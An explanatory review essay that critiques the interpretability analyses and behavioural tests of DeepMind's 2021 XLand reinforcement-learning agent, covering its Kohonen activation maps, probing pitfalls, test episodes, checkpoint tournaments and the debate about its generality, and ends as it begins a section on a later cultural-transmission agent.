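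The early generations of agents trained with "self reward-play", in which an agent earns reward for making its goal true, then for making it false again, and so on. This encourages the agent to interact with the world even when doing so might undo a rewarding state. With self reward-play and dynamic task generation, agents trained from scratch earned at least some reward in 84% of tasks after 16 billion steps. Removing parts of this method reduced the figure significantly, and agents trained without any of it learned no meaningful policy. The fifth generation learned partly by imitating the best fourth-generation agent. The researchers kept training the fourth generation alongside it for comparison, and the fifth still did better after the same amount of training.

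### Reading numbers that the designers put there

Stooke and colleagues gave the predicate predictions and option values their own outputs and designed the training around them. A researcher can therefore pause the agent and read that it gives a 97% probability to holding the purple sphere and values the sphere option above the opponent option. These readings resemble interpretability results, but the network did not develop the quantities on its own. Nobody had trained the Capture the Flag agent to report the information its researchers probed for, so a successful probe there was at least potential evidence that the agent had come to represent that information unprompted.

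The predictions and values can still help to diagnose mistakes. Suppose the agent stops with the two spheres three metres apart. If the predictor gives a high probability that they are near each other, the agent has probably misjudged the scene. If the probability is low, the prediction is correct, and the fault probably lies in how the agent chose its actions. There is good reason to take the predicate predictions at face value, because the simulator corrected them throughout training. The values deserve less trust. The name "value of option 1" describes what the designers intended that output to estimate, and without a direct comparison with the reward from that option alone, the description remains partly an assumption.

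The predictor's training also affects what researchers can conclude from other parts of the network, because it adjusted the LSTM as well as the predictor to reduce the penalty for wrong predictions. If a probe found the fact "the purple sphere is near the yellow sphere" in the LSTM's activations, this would also be partly a result of the designers' labels. Stronger evidence of an unprompted representation would have to come from facts that training did not label, such as whether the agent is holding anything when its goal does not mention holding.

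## What the 2021 activation maps found

Stooke and colleagues also searched the 2021 XLand agent's activations for facts the agent had no dedicated output for, such as whether it was holding something or earning reward. They fitted a Kohonen map, a grid of reference points that groups similar activations without using labels, to each of three parts of the network: the output of the LSTM memory, the goal embedding and the output of the GOAT module. Researchers can use a Kohonen map to picture all of an agent's internal states, to picture its state at one moment, and to test what its activations contain, though they often use a separate tool for each.

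### Fitting the maps

At any moment, a module's output is a list of numbers (256 each for the memory and the goal embedding), which marks a point in a 256-dimensional space. For each module, the researchers placed 900 reference points among the recorded activations. They call these points Kohonen neurons, but "map units" is a less confusing name because the points are not part of the agent's network.

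Each unit also has a fixed place on a 30 by 30 grid, which the researchers bent into a disc. To fit the map, they took an activation and moved the nearest unit slightly towards it. They also moved that unit's neighbours on the grid, by smaller amounts. They did this for 5,000 rounds of 100 activations each. Because neighbours move together, units close on the disc tend to end up close among the activations, so the disc gives a flat picture of the larger space.

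Let x be an activation, hᵢ the position of unit i among the activations, and dᵢ the distance on the grid from unit i to the winner. Fitting reduces the sum, over all units, of

w(dᵢ) · ‖x − hᵢ‖²,

where the weight w sets how strongly x pulls on each unit. The paper's text says that the pull weakens with distance, but its printed formula, w(d) = max(0, 3 / (3 − d)), makes the pull grow. Turning the fraction over gives the behaviour that the text describes.

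| Grid steps from the winner | Weight in the printed formula | Weight with the fraction turned over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 3 | undefined (division by zero) | 0 |

The same formula appears in the copy of Stooke and colleagues' paper on co-author Anuj Mahajan's website. It is almost certainly a misprint, because it stops working three steps from the winning unit. The mistake matters little for the results, which depend only on where the units ended up. If the researchers did use the printed formula, the units would fit the activations less closely, and the maps would probably understate what the activations contain.

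The paper's main text also gives a figure of 30,000 episodes on test tasks, while its appendix gives 3,000, with 60 moments from each, for a total of 180,000 states. The maps probably use the smaller figure, since it matches that total. Each unit would then have an average of 200 states, many from the same few episodes.

### From colours to scores

The researchers assigned every state to its nearest unit. For each property, such as "the agent is holding an object", they then coloured each unit by the fraction of its states in which the property was true, from blue for none to bright yellow for all. If 200 states belong to a unit and the agent is holding an object in 150 of them, the unit's value is 0.75.

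A coloured map can serve as a decoder. It predicts "true" for a state if the value of the state's unit reaches some threshold. Stooke and colleagues scored these predictions by balanced accuracy, the average of two hit rates:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of true cases labelled true + share of false cases labelled false).

Guessing scores 50%. The researchers used whichever threshold gave the highest score, and they counted a property as present in a module if the score was at least 80%. In the figure of the maps, they shaded out the combinations that scored below 80% and described them as not statistically significant, although the 80% cutoff is not a significance test.

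Stooke and colleagues describe the decoder as a majority vote within each unit, but their formula allows thresholds well below half. Labelling a unit "true" raises the score whenever the property is more common in that unit than in the data as a whole. If a property holds in 10% of all states, the best decoder will therefore label a unit "true" even if the property holds in only 12% of that unit's states.

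A decoder can have a balanced accuracy of 80% even when most of its detections are wrong. Suppose a property is true in 100 of 1,000 states, and the decoder is right about 80% of the true cases and 80% of the false ones. It flags 80 of the 100 true cases and also 180 of the 900 false ones, so only 80 of its 260 flags, or about 31%, are correct. A decoder that is right about 65% of the true cases and 95% of the false ones has the same balanced accuracy, but about 59% of its flags are correct. Balanced accuracy is still a sensible choice for rare properties, because a decoder that always outputs "false" scores only 50%. But a property can meet the threshold even if its signal would be too unreliable for an agent to act on.

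The scores also appear to come from the same data used to fit the maps. As Stooke and colleagues describe it, one set of states determined the units' positions, the colours, the threshold and the final score. The agent had not trained on the tasks, but the researchers describe no separate set of states for testing the decoder.

This probably inflates the scores only a little for the memory and the GOAT module, whose outputs change at every step. With 200 independent states per unit, a label assigned to each state by coin toss would score about 53%. States from the same episode are not independent, so the true inflation is somewhat larger.

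The goal embedding is more vulnerable. It depends only on the goal, which stays the same throughout an episode, so 3,000 episodes give at most 3,000 distinct embeddings, or about three per unit. Suppose each unit covers three goals, and a coin toss labels each goal true or false. All three labels agree a quarter of the time, and otherwise the majority label is right for two of the three goals. The decoder would then score about 75% on random labels, so a threshold of 80% would be only slightly above chance.

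Research on probes of language models has dealt with the same problem. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) warns that a large probe may learn the task itself and also needs more data. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that a nonlinear probe may memorise its training set, and it recommends checking the probe's selectivity, usually by comparing its score on the real labels with its score on arbitrary ones. A Kohonen map places its units without using labels, which limits how far it can adapt to the question, but its 900 adjustable colours still leave plenty of room for memorising a few thousand goals.

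### What the researchers looked for

Stooke and colleagues defined ten properties, but the table combines the last four into two rows. "Predictions" are the agent's trained estimates of whether each predicate in its goal is true.

| Property | When it counts as true | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the episode | The moment falls in roughly the first half | In the memory and GOAT outputs, but not the goal embedding |
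| Holding | The agent is holding any object | In the memory and GOAT outputs, but not the goal embedding |
| High value estimate | The estimate of future reward exceeds a set level | Tracked by a single map unit |
| Rewarding state | The current reward is 1 | Clearly represented |
| Rewarding state, predictions correct | The reward is 1 and the predictions for the satisfied option are all correct | Very well represented |
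| All predictions correct | The predictions for every option are all correct | In none of the three modules |
| One or several predicates missing | There is no reward, and one change, or more than one, would bring it | In the goal embedding and the GOAT output |
| One or several options | The goal has one option, or more than one | In the goal embedding, but not the GOAT output |

Some of these results follow from the way the designers connected the network, and others required it to learn something.

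### Time and held objects

The goal embedding receives no observations, so it can reflect what the agent is holding only to the extent that some goals lead to more holding than others. It cannot reflect the time at all, because the researchers took the same 60 moments from every episode, with the same number in the first half. Every unit on the goal-embedding map therefore has the same colour for "early in the episode", and the score has to be 50%.

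The agent's input at every step includes whether it is holding something. Its memory only had to pass this information on, so finding it there is weak evidence that the agent learned anything.

Time is a more interesting case because the agent's inputs don't include a clock. The agent may have learned to keep track of time. But a recurrent network's activations can also drift from their starting values even if the network has learned nothing, and the agent's behavior changes over an episode, as it searches more early on and stays put more after succeeding. A decoder could use any of these to distinguish early from late in an episode. Running the same analysis on an untrained network, as the Capture the Flag researchers did with their probes, would have shown how much of the result depended on training.

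Both facts are still present in the GOAT output, from which the policy selects actions. Stooke and colleagues infer that the information is probably useful for choosing actions or estimating value. This is doubtful for time, because the agent discounts future reward by 1% per step. An agent that earns reward at every step would have a discounted total of about 100 at the start of an episode and 99 at the halfway point, so whether the episode is in its first or second half makes almost no direct difference to the value.

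Information can also remain in a network without serving any purpose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes such information as left over from earlier processing. The GOAT output is an average of material from the memory, so a strong signal there could appear in the output by default.

### Being in a rewarding state

The result for rewarding states is the most informative of the ten. The policy never receives the reward, so the network has to infer success from the scene and the goal, which the GOAT module combines. The paper's illustrations of single episodes show a unit for rewarding states on that module's map. Stooke and colleagues conclude that the agent can reason from its images about how objects are related and how those relations correspond to the logic of its goal.

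Training was very likely to produce some signal of success in the network. The network is trained to predict predicates, and these predictions feed into the GOAT module and cover the facts that determine the reward. The module's output also has to support an estimate of future reward, and an agent that is earning reward now will often still be earning it a moment later. The network still had to learn to combine the goal with the scene, so the finding supports a limited form of the researchers' conclusion.

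It is less clear that the map detected success itself. An agent that has reached a rewarding state tends to stay there, and its previous action is among its inputs. If the agent's memory distinguishes standing still beside some objects from moving around, that difference could carry over into the GOAT output. A map could then detect most rewarding states without detecting whether the goal was satisfied.

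*Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes the same problem in language models. A probe for grammatical category may instead be detecting which word is present, and still get the category right because particular words usually belong to particular categories. The paper concludes that researchers have to control for correlated features before they say what a probe has found.

The network very likely has some internal signal of success, because something inside it must change when the goal is satisfied, or the agent would not stop at the right time. But this does not show that the activation map reflects that signal rather than the agent's stillness afterward.

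Because the memory does not receive the goal, researchers could test what the map detects by taking the memory's recorded output, giving the GOAT module a different goal and recomputing the module's output. Any trace of standing still would remain the same, but whether the state was rewarding would often change. If the map changed to match, it would be detecting whether the goal was satisfied.

The stricter property, a rewarding state in which the relevant predictions are correct, adds little. Stooke and colleagues label it "rewarding state and knows it" in their figure. Suppose 300 of 1,000 states are rewarding, and the predictions for the satisfied option are correct in 285 of them. A decoder that detected every rewarding state, but had no information about whether the predictions were correct, would find all 285 cases and raise 15 false alarms among the other 715 states, for a balanced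 accuracy of about 99%. A high score for the stricter property is therefore expected if the predictor is usually right and the map detects rewarding states.

The researchers also used the GOAT map to show the agent's state at single moments, colouring each unit by how far its activity was from its average. In one episode, the pattern ten seconds in looked very similar to the pattern at the end of the episode in which the agent took the black pyramid to the yellow sphere. They say they recognise it as the pattern of a "content" agent. They compared the patterns by eye, although they could have measured the distance between the two activations.

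In a third episode, the agent was arranging three cubes and stopped when they reached a rewarding arrangement. According to Stooke and colleagues, its internal state and value estimate were still "clearly not content" at that point. The agent stopped without showing the pattern described above, so that pattern cannot be what always makes it stop.

### Missing predicates and the number of options

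Stooke and colleagues asked whether the agent is aware of how many predicates it still has to change to earn reward. On the goal-embedding map, states with several missing predicates form a small island near the edge of the disc, inside a larger region of states with exactly one missing.

The goal embedding cannot contain this kind of awareness, because it has no information about the current state of the world and stays the same throughout an episode. It can, however, contain the form of the goal. With the goal "hold the purple sphere", at most one predicate is unsatisfied. With a single option that combines three predicates, two or three are often unsatisfied. A decoder that distinguishes simple goals from complex ones can therefore guess the number of unsatisfied predicates well without any information about the agent's progress.

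The GOAT output combines the goal and the scene, so it could contain a real count of missing predicates. Stooke and colleagues report that the information is preserved, but that states with one or several missing predicates occupy similar regions of the map. They suggest that the distinction matters less once the network only has to choose an action and estimate value. The form of the goal might also explain this result. Researchers could test this by comparing only states that share a goal, which would remove the difference between simple and complex goals.

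The number of options can be decoded from the goal embedding, which is unsurprising because the embedding is built from a sum with one term per option.

More surprisingly, the number of options can no longer be decoded after the GOAT module. Stooke and colleagues take this to suggest that any decision that depends on this number happens at the level of the goal embedding. There is a simpler explanation in how the module is wired. It uses the goal as a query and does not copy it into the output, so details of the goal can survive only through their effect on what the module reads. The number of options could easily be lost at this step even if the network had used it just before.

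### The options the agent was not pursuing

Stooke and colleagues asked whether the agent represents the predicates of all its options, including those it may not be pursuing, and found this information in none of the three modules. Their strongest conclusion, drawn from this result, is that the agent's understanding of the world is very good but focused, and that the agent attends mainly to what matters for its current option.

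The appendix defines the property differently, as true when every predicate prediction is correct. The decoder therefore had to detect whether the agent's predictions contained a mistake, which doesn't test whether its activations contain the facts. If the predictions were all correct in 90% of states and the mistakes fell at random, the network would have nearly complete information about every option. But no decoder could tell when a mistake had occurred, so balanced accuracy would be about 50%.

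Successful training should in fact produce a low score. The predictor takes the memory output as its input, so if that output clearly showed when the predictor was about to be wrong, training could have used the same information to correct the prediction. The predictor's training also covered every predicate in the goal, whichever option the agent was pursuing, so it pushed the memory to hold the information that the researchers report as missing. They could have tested their claim directly by choosing one predicate from an option the agent was ignoring and trying to decode whether it was true.

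Even with a better definition, failure on a Kohonen map would be weak evidence that the activations lack the information. The map sorts activations by overall distance, so it captures the largest differences between them and can miss small ones. For example, an activation might have 255 numbers that vary widely with the agent's surroundings and one that is 0 when a predicate is false and 0.1 when it is true. A linear probe could use that last number to classify every case correctly. On a Kohonen map, the other 255 numbers would determine the nearest unit, so each unit would contain a mixture of true and false cases and the score would be close to chance.

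According to *Probing Classifiers*, researchers often take a low probe score as a sign that a property is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that a low score can mean either that the information is missing or that the probe is not expressive enough to find it. The maps did detect several other properties in the same activations, so the negative results indicate that any information the network holds about the undetected properties is not among the largest differences between its states. A policy can still respond strongly to a small difference if its weights amplify it.

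### Single map units

The researchers also asked whether a single unit could represent a property by itself. They report single units that track each of four properties with balanced accuracy above 75%: being early in the episode, having a high value estimate, being in a rewarding state, and missing several predicates.

The main text's rule for this test cannot work because it compares a unit's colour, which is the same for every state, with a threshold. The rule would always give the same answer and score exactly 50%. The appendix gives a usable rule, which compares the distributions of each unit's activity when the property is true and when it is false, then predicts whichever is more likely given the observed activity.

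Choosing the best of 900 units on the same data inflates the score, but with thousands of episodes, chance alone is very unlikely to raise it from 50% to 75%. The result for high value estimates is largely due to the network's architecture, because the network computes that estimate from the GOAT output and the last reward. A score of 75% is also below the threshold the researchers set for whole maps.

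Each map unit represents a typical pattern across a module's entire output, so it is not comparable to the selective neurons in the Capture the Flag agent. Stooke and colleagues compare it to a distributed concept. The advantage of this method is that the researchers placed the units without using the properties they would later look for. If a unit tracks rewarding states, success must therefore be associated with a fairly common and distinctive pattern of activity.

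### Properties that nobody tested

The researchers still chose the ten properties themselves, and a property can score well without being the best description of a region of the map. The region they coloured for "rewarding state" might match "standing still", "looking at two objects" or "no obstacle ahead" better. They could have started from the map instead, by picking a region, watching the episodes that pass through it and looking for what those moments have in common.

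More recent work has tried to reduce this dependence on the researcher's guesses. *Beyond Decodability* points out that a high decoding score shows that information is available but not how much it shapes the representation. It proposes the reverse, an "encoding probe" that tries to reconstruct the activations from candidate features. For the XLand agent, researchers could try to reconstruct the GOAT output from the agent's movement, the objects in view and the reward. If adding the reward barely improved the reconstruction, the apparent signal of success would mostly be a signal of something else. Researchers would still choose the candidate features, but whatever part of the activations those features could not reconstruct would indicate how much they had missed.

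### Whether the agent used the information

The most general objection, which applies even to a perfect score, is that the network may not use information its activations contain. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the distinction between information being available and being causally used as well established.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a minimal example. A network has to report a label Z, which is either 0 or 1. It scores the answer "0" as 0 and the answer "1" as Z − 2, then picks the answer with the higher score. The second score is always −2 or −1, so the network always answers "0". Yet anyone who reads the second score can recover Z perfectly, so the information reaches the last stage before the answer without affecting it.

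Trained networks can also contain information that their outputs do not reflect. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a language model answered incorrectly. In one setting, a linear probe of the model's final layer recovered the right answer in 73.9% of these trials, about 37 times the rate expected by chance. The XLand agent may likewise have contained information that its policy did not use. For example, if the agent did not respond to a satisfied goal, a map might still show the state as rewarding.

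The network's structure makes it more plausible that the signal of success affected behaviour. The policy receives the GOAT output directly, so the facts found there could have influenced actions. The module also does not pass everything on, since some information from earlier stages, such as the number of options, was no longer decodable at that point. But information can reach the policy without affecting actions, as the example of the ignored score shows. The module probably does not filter strictly for usefulness, since an almost useless distinction between early and late seems to have survived.

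To find out whether the agent relies on a signal, researchers have to alter that signal. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes work that removed information about parts of speech from a language model's activations, so researchers can check what the model can still do without it. Stooke and colleagues changed no activations. They could have used their maps to shift the GOAT output towards the unit for rewarding states while the agent was still searching, then watched whether it stopped. Researchers have since run such experiments on other agents, but the remaining evidence about how the 2021 XLand agent used its goal comes from its behaviour.

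## What test tasks showed about the 2021 agent

An agent's behaviour can help show whether it acts on the information in its activations. Stooke and colleagues tested the final 2021 agent on 11,746 generated tasks, made by pairing each of 1,678 combinations of world and game with each of seven co-players. The co-players ranged from one that never moved to agents trained on simpler tasks. The agent earned reward in 95% of the tasks.

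The researchers examined the other 5% of tasks and concluded that a human could not have solved them either. Nearly all of them required the agent to make the opponent go onto a particular floor or hold an object, which a player usually can't force. In one other task, a simulation bug had put the target object out of reach.

An agent needs only one rewarding step out of 900 to count as having earned reward, so agents that perform very differently can meet this standard. For example, both the fourth- and fifth-generation agents met it in a hand-authored task that required keeping a sphere off the floor at the bottom of a slope without holding it. The fourth-generation agent lifted the sphere and dropped it, earning reward only while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw it up the slope and blocked it with its body, often pinning it against a wall for the rest of the episode.

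The final agent's median score on the test games was 112% of the estimated best score. It could exceed 100% because the estimate came from a fixed set of other agents, which the final agent often outperformed. On the 42 hand-authored tasks, all kept out of training, it earned reward in 36 and collected an average of 585 out of a possible 900. Many of these tasks involved situations that the task generator rarely or never produced, so they are a better test of how the agent handled unfamiliar ones.

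### The improvised ramp

In one episode, the agent had to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor that had no ramp. It moved around the raised block, then started throwing objects. After about five seconds, a slab it had thrown landed partly on the upper floor, and the agent used its gadget to freeze the slab in place. A moment later the agent could see both the slab and the pyramid, and its value estimate rose sharply. It then walked up the slab to the pyramid.

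Stooke and colleagues say the rise suggests that the agent understood it had found a solution. They are less sure why it threw objects around. It may have been looking for a ramp hidden under them, or it may have a general habit of moving things around when it has no better option.

If this was a habit, the agent was not trying to build a ramp. It would have thrown objects until one happened to land in a useful place, then walked up it towards the target, as it had often walked up slopes in training. The order of events fits this reading. The reported jump in predicted reward came only once the frozen slab was in front of the agent, whereas an agent carrying out a plan might be expected to predict more reward as the plan came together.

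The freezing is harder to explain as luck, since the agent froze the slab just when that was useful. But an agent that froze thrown objects all the time would sometimes do so at the right moment. The researchers don't report how often the agent froze slabs that had landed in useless positions, which would help distinguish these explanations.

The agent's training could well have produced a habit of throwing things. The first two generations trained with self reward-play, which encouraged them to disturb the world. Each later generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous generation only at steps that followed an unrewarded step, so it copied how that agent behaved while the goal was still unmet.

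It is also unclear how often the agent built ramps. A 2021 forum post, *Did they or didn't they learn tool use*, questions whether DeepMind cherry-picked the successes, since its video shows several but the paper lists no reward at all for Tool Use Climb 1, a task that requires using objects to reach a higher floor. The two results could both be genuine if ramp-building depends heavily on chance, because the agent would then succeed in some worlds and fail in others that look similar. The episode shows that the agent could use a ramp it had made, but showing that it could make one reliably would require a success rate over many attempts.

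### The three cubes

In another episode, the agent was in a large open room with three cubes. Its goal had a single option with three predicates: the black cube near the purple one, the yellow cube near the purple one, and the black and yellow cubes not near each other. The solution is to put the cubes in a line with the purple one in the middle.

One of the eight true-or-false combinations of these predicates gives reward. Far fewer than one in eight physical arrangements do, because most positions in a large room leave the cubes too far apart, so an agent that pushed the cubes around without regard to the goal would rarely succeed.

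The agent began by bringing all three cubes together. At about ten seconds, it looked over an arrangement in which yellow and black were too close, then moved the cubes again. It kept doing this until, after about 50 seconds, it reached an arrangement that satisfied the goal, looked it over and stopped. Stooke and colleagues call this experimentation and suggest that it is a fallback for tasks the agent can't solve by understanding them.

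"Experimentation" could mean that the agent used what went wrong in one attempt to choose the next, or that it kept rearranging the cubes at random until it recognised success. The two would lead to different moves after a failure. If yellow and black are too close but the other two conditions hold, an agent that has identified the problem should move yellow or black, because moving purple can't fix it. An agent rearranging at random would move purple about as often as the others. The agent took 50 seconds, which makes random rearrangement plausible, but one episode is little evidence of its usual performance.

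The agent may have stopped because it recognised that the arrangement was correct, or for another reason. Its policy receives no reward, so it would have needed some other way to recognise success. Its value estimate was still low when it stopped, so the estimate did not reflect any such recognition. Repeating the task many times would show whether the agent stops mainly at correct arrangements or also at incorrect ones.

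### The "content" pattern

Stooke and colleagues recognised the activation pattern of a "content" agent in the option-switching and ramp episodes, but not in the cube episode. The word "content" suggests that the agent registers when it has achieved its goal.

A high value estimate is a simpler explanation for the pattern. The agent was predicting a lot of reward in both episodes where the pattern appeared. The pattern was absent in the cube episode, where the agent was earning reward but predicting little. It therefore tracked predicted reward rather than success. This is expected because the network computes its value estimates from the same activations. Three episodes are too few to settle the question, but a larger sample could if it included moments when the agent was succeeding but predicting little reward and moments when it was wrongly predicting a lot.

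### Changing the goal partway through

During training, the goal given to the agent stayed the same throughout each episode. Stooke and colleagues tested the effect of changing it partway through. They sampled 500 tasks whose goals consisted of one predicate, such as being near a particular object, and used co-players that did nothing. Each episode lasted 1,350 steps, one and a half times the usual length. The agent had one goal for the first 450 steps and another for the remaining 900, and only the second part counted towards its score.

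For comparison, the researchers ran the agent with its memory erased when the goal changed, as if a new episode were starting. The two versions scored almost exactly the same, so pursuing the first goal did not keep the agent stuck on it long enough to lower its average score.

This result is unsurprising because the goal never enters the agent's recurrent memory, which could preserve the old goal only through traces of what the agent had been doing and seeing. These traces did little harm on simple goals. The experiment did not test goals with several options, or opponents who might exploit a brief hesitation.

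When the goal changed, the agent had already spent a minute in the world and might have seen the object it now needed. Remembering where that object was should have given it an advantage over the version with no memory, but the two nearly tied. The tasks may have been too easy for such knowledge to matter, or the agent may have retained little about the layout. Memory could also have helped, but only enough to offset some interference from the old goal. The average score doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

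Because the researchers changed an input, the result shows that the agent's behaviour depends on the goal it is given. A network that had only learned which movements suit each combination of goal and scene would pass the same test, so the result does not show that the network contains a goal of its own that persists and guides action.

The test also does not show that the agent interprets the goal as its designers do. Suppose it responds to "purple sphere on the orange floor" by carrying the sphere to any brightly coloured floor. It would change its behaviour promptly when given this goal, and would often score well, while pursuing a slightly different goal. Only a world where another bright floor is closer to the sphere than the orange floor is would reveal the difference.

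### Tournaments between checkpoints

Stooke and colleagues also examined how the agent's behaviour towards other players changed with training. They saved 13 copies (checkpoints) of the fifth-generation agent, one every 10 billion steps, and played each against all 13, including itself, for 169 pairings. None of the agents had trained against these checkpoints. In hide and seek and Chicken, each pairing played one episode in each of 1,000 worlds. In the third game, conflict avoidance, each pairing played 1,000 episodes in a single world, according to the appendix, although the paper's main text implies the same setup as for the other two games.

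In hide and seek, the seeker earns reward whenever it sees the hider, and the hider earns reward whenever it is out of sight. Later checkpoints were better in both roles, but the roles improved at different times. For a while, hiders kept improving while no later seeker did better than the earliest one. Then hiding stalled and seeking improved, and the role that was improving switched several more times. The researchers had excluded hide and seek from training, but the agent did play games in which one player had to see another player with a different goal. They suggest that it learned to hide and seek from these games.

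#### Conflict avoidance

In this game, one player earned reward for putting either the purple or the yellow sphere on the orange floor. The other needed the yellow sphere on the grey floor. The first player could avoid competing for the yellow sphere by choosing the purple one. Both spheres were equally far away, so distance didn't favor either choice.

More training made the first player more likely to choose purple, which Stooke and colleagues interpret as a growing tendency to avoid conflict. This did not, on average, raise its score when it played a copy of itself. Early checkpoints, which did not avoid the conflict, scored lower against better-trained opponents.

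A growing preference for purple spheres, or for the side of the room where the purple sphere lay, would produce the same trend. The agent can't see the other player's goal, so it could deliberately avoid a conflict only by noticing the other player heading for the yellow sphere. The paper describes no version in which the spheres swapped colours or places. If the agent responds to the other player, it should switch to yellow when the other player needs purple.

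One hand-authored task, a game modelled on rock-paper-scissors, is evidence against a general tendency to avoid conflict. The opponent always tried to hold the yellow sphere. The fifth-generation agent could have earned reward by holding the purple sphere, which counters yellow, and leaving the opponent alone. Instead, it stole the yellow sphere and kept it while the opponent tried to take it back, which also earned reward.

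#### Chicken

In Chicken, a standard game in game theory, each player can cooperate or try to dominate. A player gains most by dominating while the other cooperates, but if both try to dominate, both lose. The XLand version gave each player one cooperative option and two dominating ones. The cooperative option required the opponent to see a yellow pyramid, and both dominating options required the agent to see it while the opponent did not. Each dominating option had one further condition about which other objects were in view of one another, and the cooperative option had two.

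Stooke and colleagues represented the higher payoff for dominating by providing two options instead of one. The rewards differ from those of the original game because XLand limits reward to 1 per step.

| Choices | Payoffs in Chicken | Highest reward per step in XLand |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| One cooperates, the other dominates | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Both dominate | 0 and 0 | 1 for one player only |

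A dominating player thus had two ways to earn the reward but could not earn a larger one, which removed most of the temptation that makes Chicken a dilemma.

The agent dominated more against very early checkpoints, and it cooperated more with copies of itself as training progressed. The researchers explain this by saying that cooperation takes two capable players. The rules of this version support that explanation, because the cooperative option needs an opponent who looks at the pyramid, and an unskilled opponent may seldom do so. An unskilled opponent also makes the dominating options easier to complete. The agent could therefore show this pattern by taking whichever option it could complete, without any disposition to cooperate.

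### Where the agent failed

The agent never earned reward in six of the hand-authored tasks.

| Task | What the agent had to do |
|---|---|
| Find Cube With Teaser | Reach a cube that it could see but not walk to directly |
| Tool Use Climb 1 | Use objects to reach a higher floor |
| Tool Use Gap 2 | Reach an object across a wide gap |
| Make Follow Easy | Lead a co-player that follows it onto a particular floor |
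| Make Follow Hard | Do the same with a smaller, higher floor |
| Sheep Herder | Make the other player stand near certain objects |

In the gap tasks, a chasm separated the agent from its target, and the agent had to build a bridge out of objects. It earned some reward when the gap was narrow, but in tasks like Tool Use Gap 2 it fell in and could not get out. No training world contained an inescapable pit. Stooke and colleagues say this suggests that the agent assumes it can't get trapped. But the agent could have fallen in without holding that belief, because nothing in training had taught it to treat a pit differently from any other drop.

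The agent also failed at tasks that required several ramps to climb several floors, which is consistent with it having found its single ramp partly by luck. If throwing objects about produced a usable ramp in one in five episodes, two independent successes would occur in only one in 25. An agent with a method for building ramps could repeat it, but might still fail for other reasons, such as having to carry objects up to the next floor, so this evidence is only suggestive.

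In Make Follow Easy, the co-player follows the agent, so the agent only has to walk to the target floor and wait. Stooke and colleagues say the agent lacks the theory of mind, or grasp of what another player is trying to do, that it would need to manipulate its co-player. Because it can't see the co-player's goal, it would have to discover by experiment that the co-player follows it, and it did not try. The agent readily rearranged cubes but evidently did not test how other players respond.

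Another possible explanation is the choice of training tasks. Getting an opponent onto a particular floor was usually impossible, and dynamic task generation favoured tasks on which the agent already did better than a random policy. It would therefore have rejected most tasks with this goal, leaving the agent with little experience of what the goal requires.

A short period of extra training fixed the problem. The researchers trained the agent separately on hand-authored tasks, for 100 million more steps each. This took about 30 minutes per task and equaled 1% of the training between two successive checkpoints. On Make Follow Easy, the agent had earned no reward before the extra training and earned it consistently afterward. Across all the tasks tried, the average score rose from 39% of the 900-step maximum to 77%. New agents trained from scratch for the same time reached 9% and earned nothing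 on most tasks.

The agent therefore already had most of the skills that luring required, and the extra training supplied the rest, which may have been very little. In this task, walking to the target floor works whether or not the agent knows that anyone is following. Testing the trained agent in a world where the co-player runs away would show whether it had learned anything about the other player.

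### The 2021 debate about generality

DeepMind's announcement prompted a debate about how general the agent was. In *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, 1a3orn called its level of generality "entirely unprecedented" for a reinforcement learning agent, to the author's knowledge. 1a3orn also cautioned that the goals in DeepMind's video are unusually easy to understand because people wrote them based on familiar games, whereas a program assembled the training goals at random.

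A commenter in *DeepMind: Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, was more sceptical, mainly because XLand's laws of physics never change. The agent met new layouts and goals, but throughout its training it had learned how objects fall, roll and collide. The commenter thought that learning new physics on first contact would have been a much bigger achievement.

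The person who had started the discussion replied that humans also evolved in a world with fixed physics. The sceptic answered that the work's only claim to novelty was that the agent succeeded without practice, so what mattered was how much of each test task was new to it. People also have to learn a great deal about their world that evolution did not supply, as a Bronze Age smith had to learn about metals. This answer seems right as far as the evidence from XLand goes. The test tasks can't show whether the agent could learn how an unfamiliar world works, because none of them required it to.

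The sceptic also objected that the goal language only combines true-or-false facts and has no words for "every" or "some". XLand can express some goals that need these words by listing cases. "Some yellow object is near me" becomes three options, one each for the cube, sphere and pyramid. But "every cube is near some sphere" would need 27 options, and the test games allowed at most three. The other participant offered to bet that larger agents, trained for longer, would handle a richer language. The sceptic was tempted but thought the bet would be hard to define and test.

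They also disagreed about how impressive trial and error is. The sceptic thought that recognising when a goal has been met is fairly easy, and that the agent seemed less able to plan how to get there. Another commenter was impressed that the agent used trial and error on the relevant objects, did so when it had no better idea, and stopped as soon as something worked. The cube episode partly supports this, because the agent kept working with the three cubes its goal named and stopped at a correct arrangement. But it couldn't reach any other objects, so the episode isn't evidence that it picked out the relevant ones.

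That commenter also expected the agent's strategies to carry over to other simulated worlds after some further training. A reader of *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* who had worked on smaller systems of this kind was more pessimistic, arguing that realistic worlds are extremely difficult to build and that agents readily learn to exploit flaws in a physics simulator. Stooke and colleagues tested further training only within XLand, so their results don't show whether the strategies would carry over to other worlds.

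## Single neurons in an agent that learns by following an expert (2022–2023)

The 2021 XLand agent received its goal as an input, so it never had to discover during an episode what earned reward. A later DeepMind team withheld that information from an agent and gave it an expert to learn from. The team published the work first as a preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022), and then in a journal as *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (2023). "Cultural transmission", a term from the study of how people and animals pass on knowledge, here means that the agent does better after watching an expert and keeps that improvement once the expert has gone. The researchers also looked inside the agent's memory for single neurons involved in this.

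### The hidden order

The task space, GoalCycle3D, is separate from XLand but follows the same scheme of worlds, games and co-players. A program generates a square world with bumpy ground and obstacles, then places at least four large coloured spheres in it. Players earn reward by visiting the spheres in a particular cyclic order, in either direction. The agent is not told the order.

The first sphere a player enters always gives +1, and so does each later sphere that continues the correct order. A wrong sphere gives −1 and becomes the new starting point. Returning to the sphere just left gives 0. With n spheres there are (n − 1)! cyclic orders, two of which are correct, so a random guess has a 1/3 chance of being correct with four spheres and a 1/12 chance with five.

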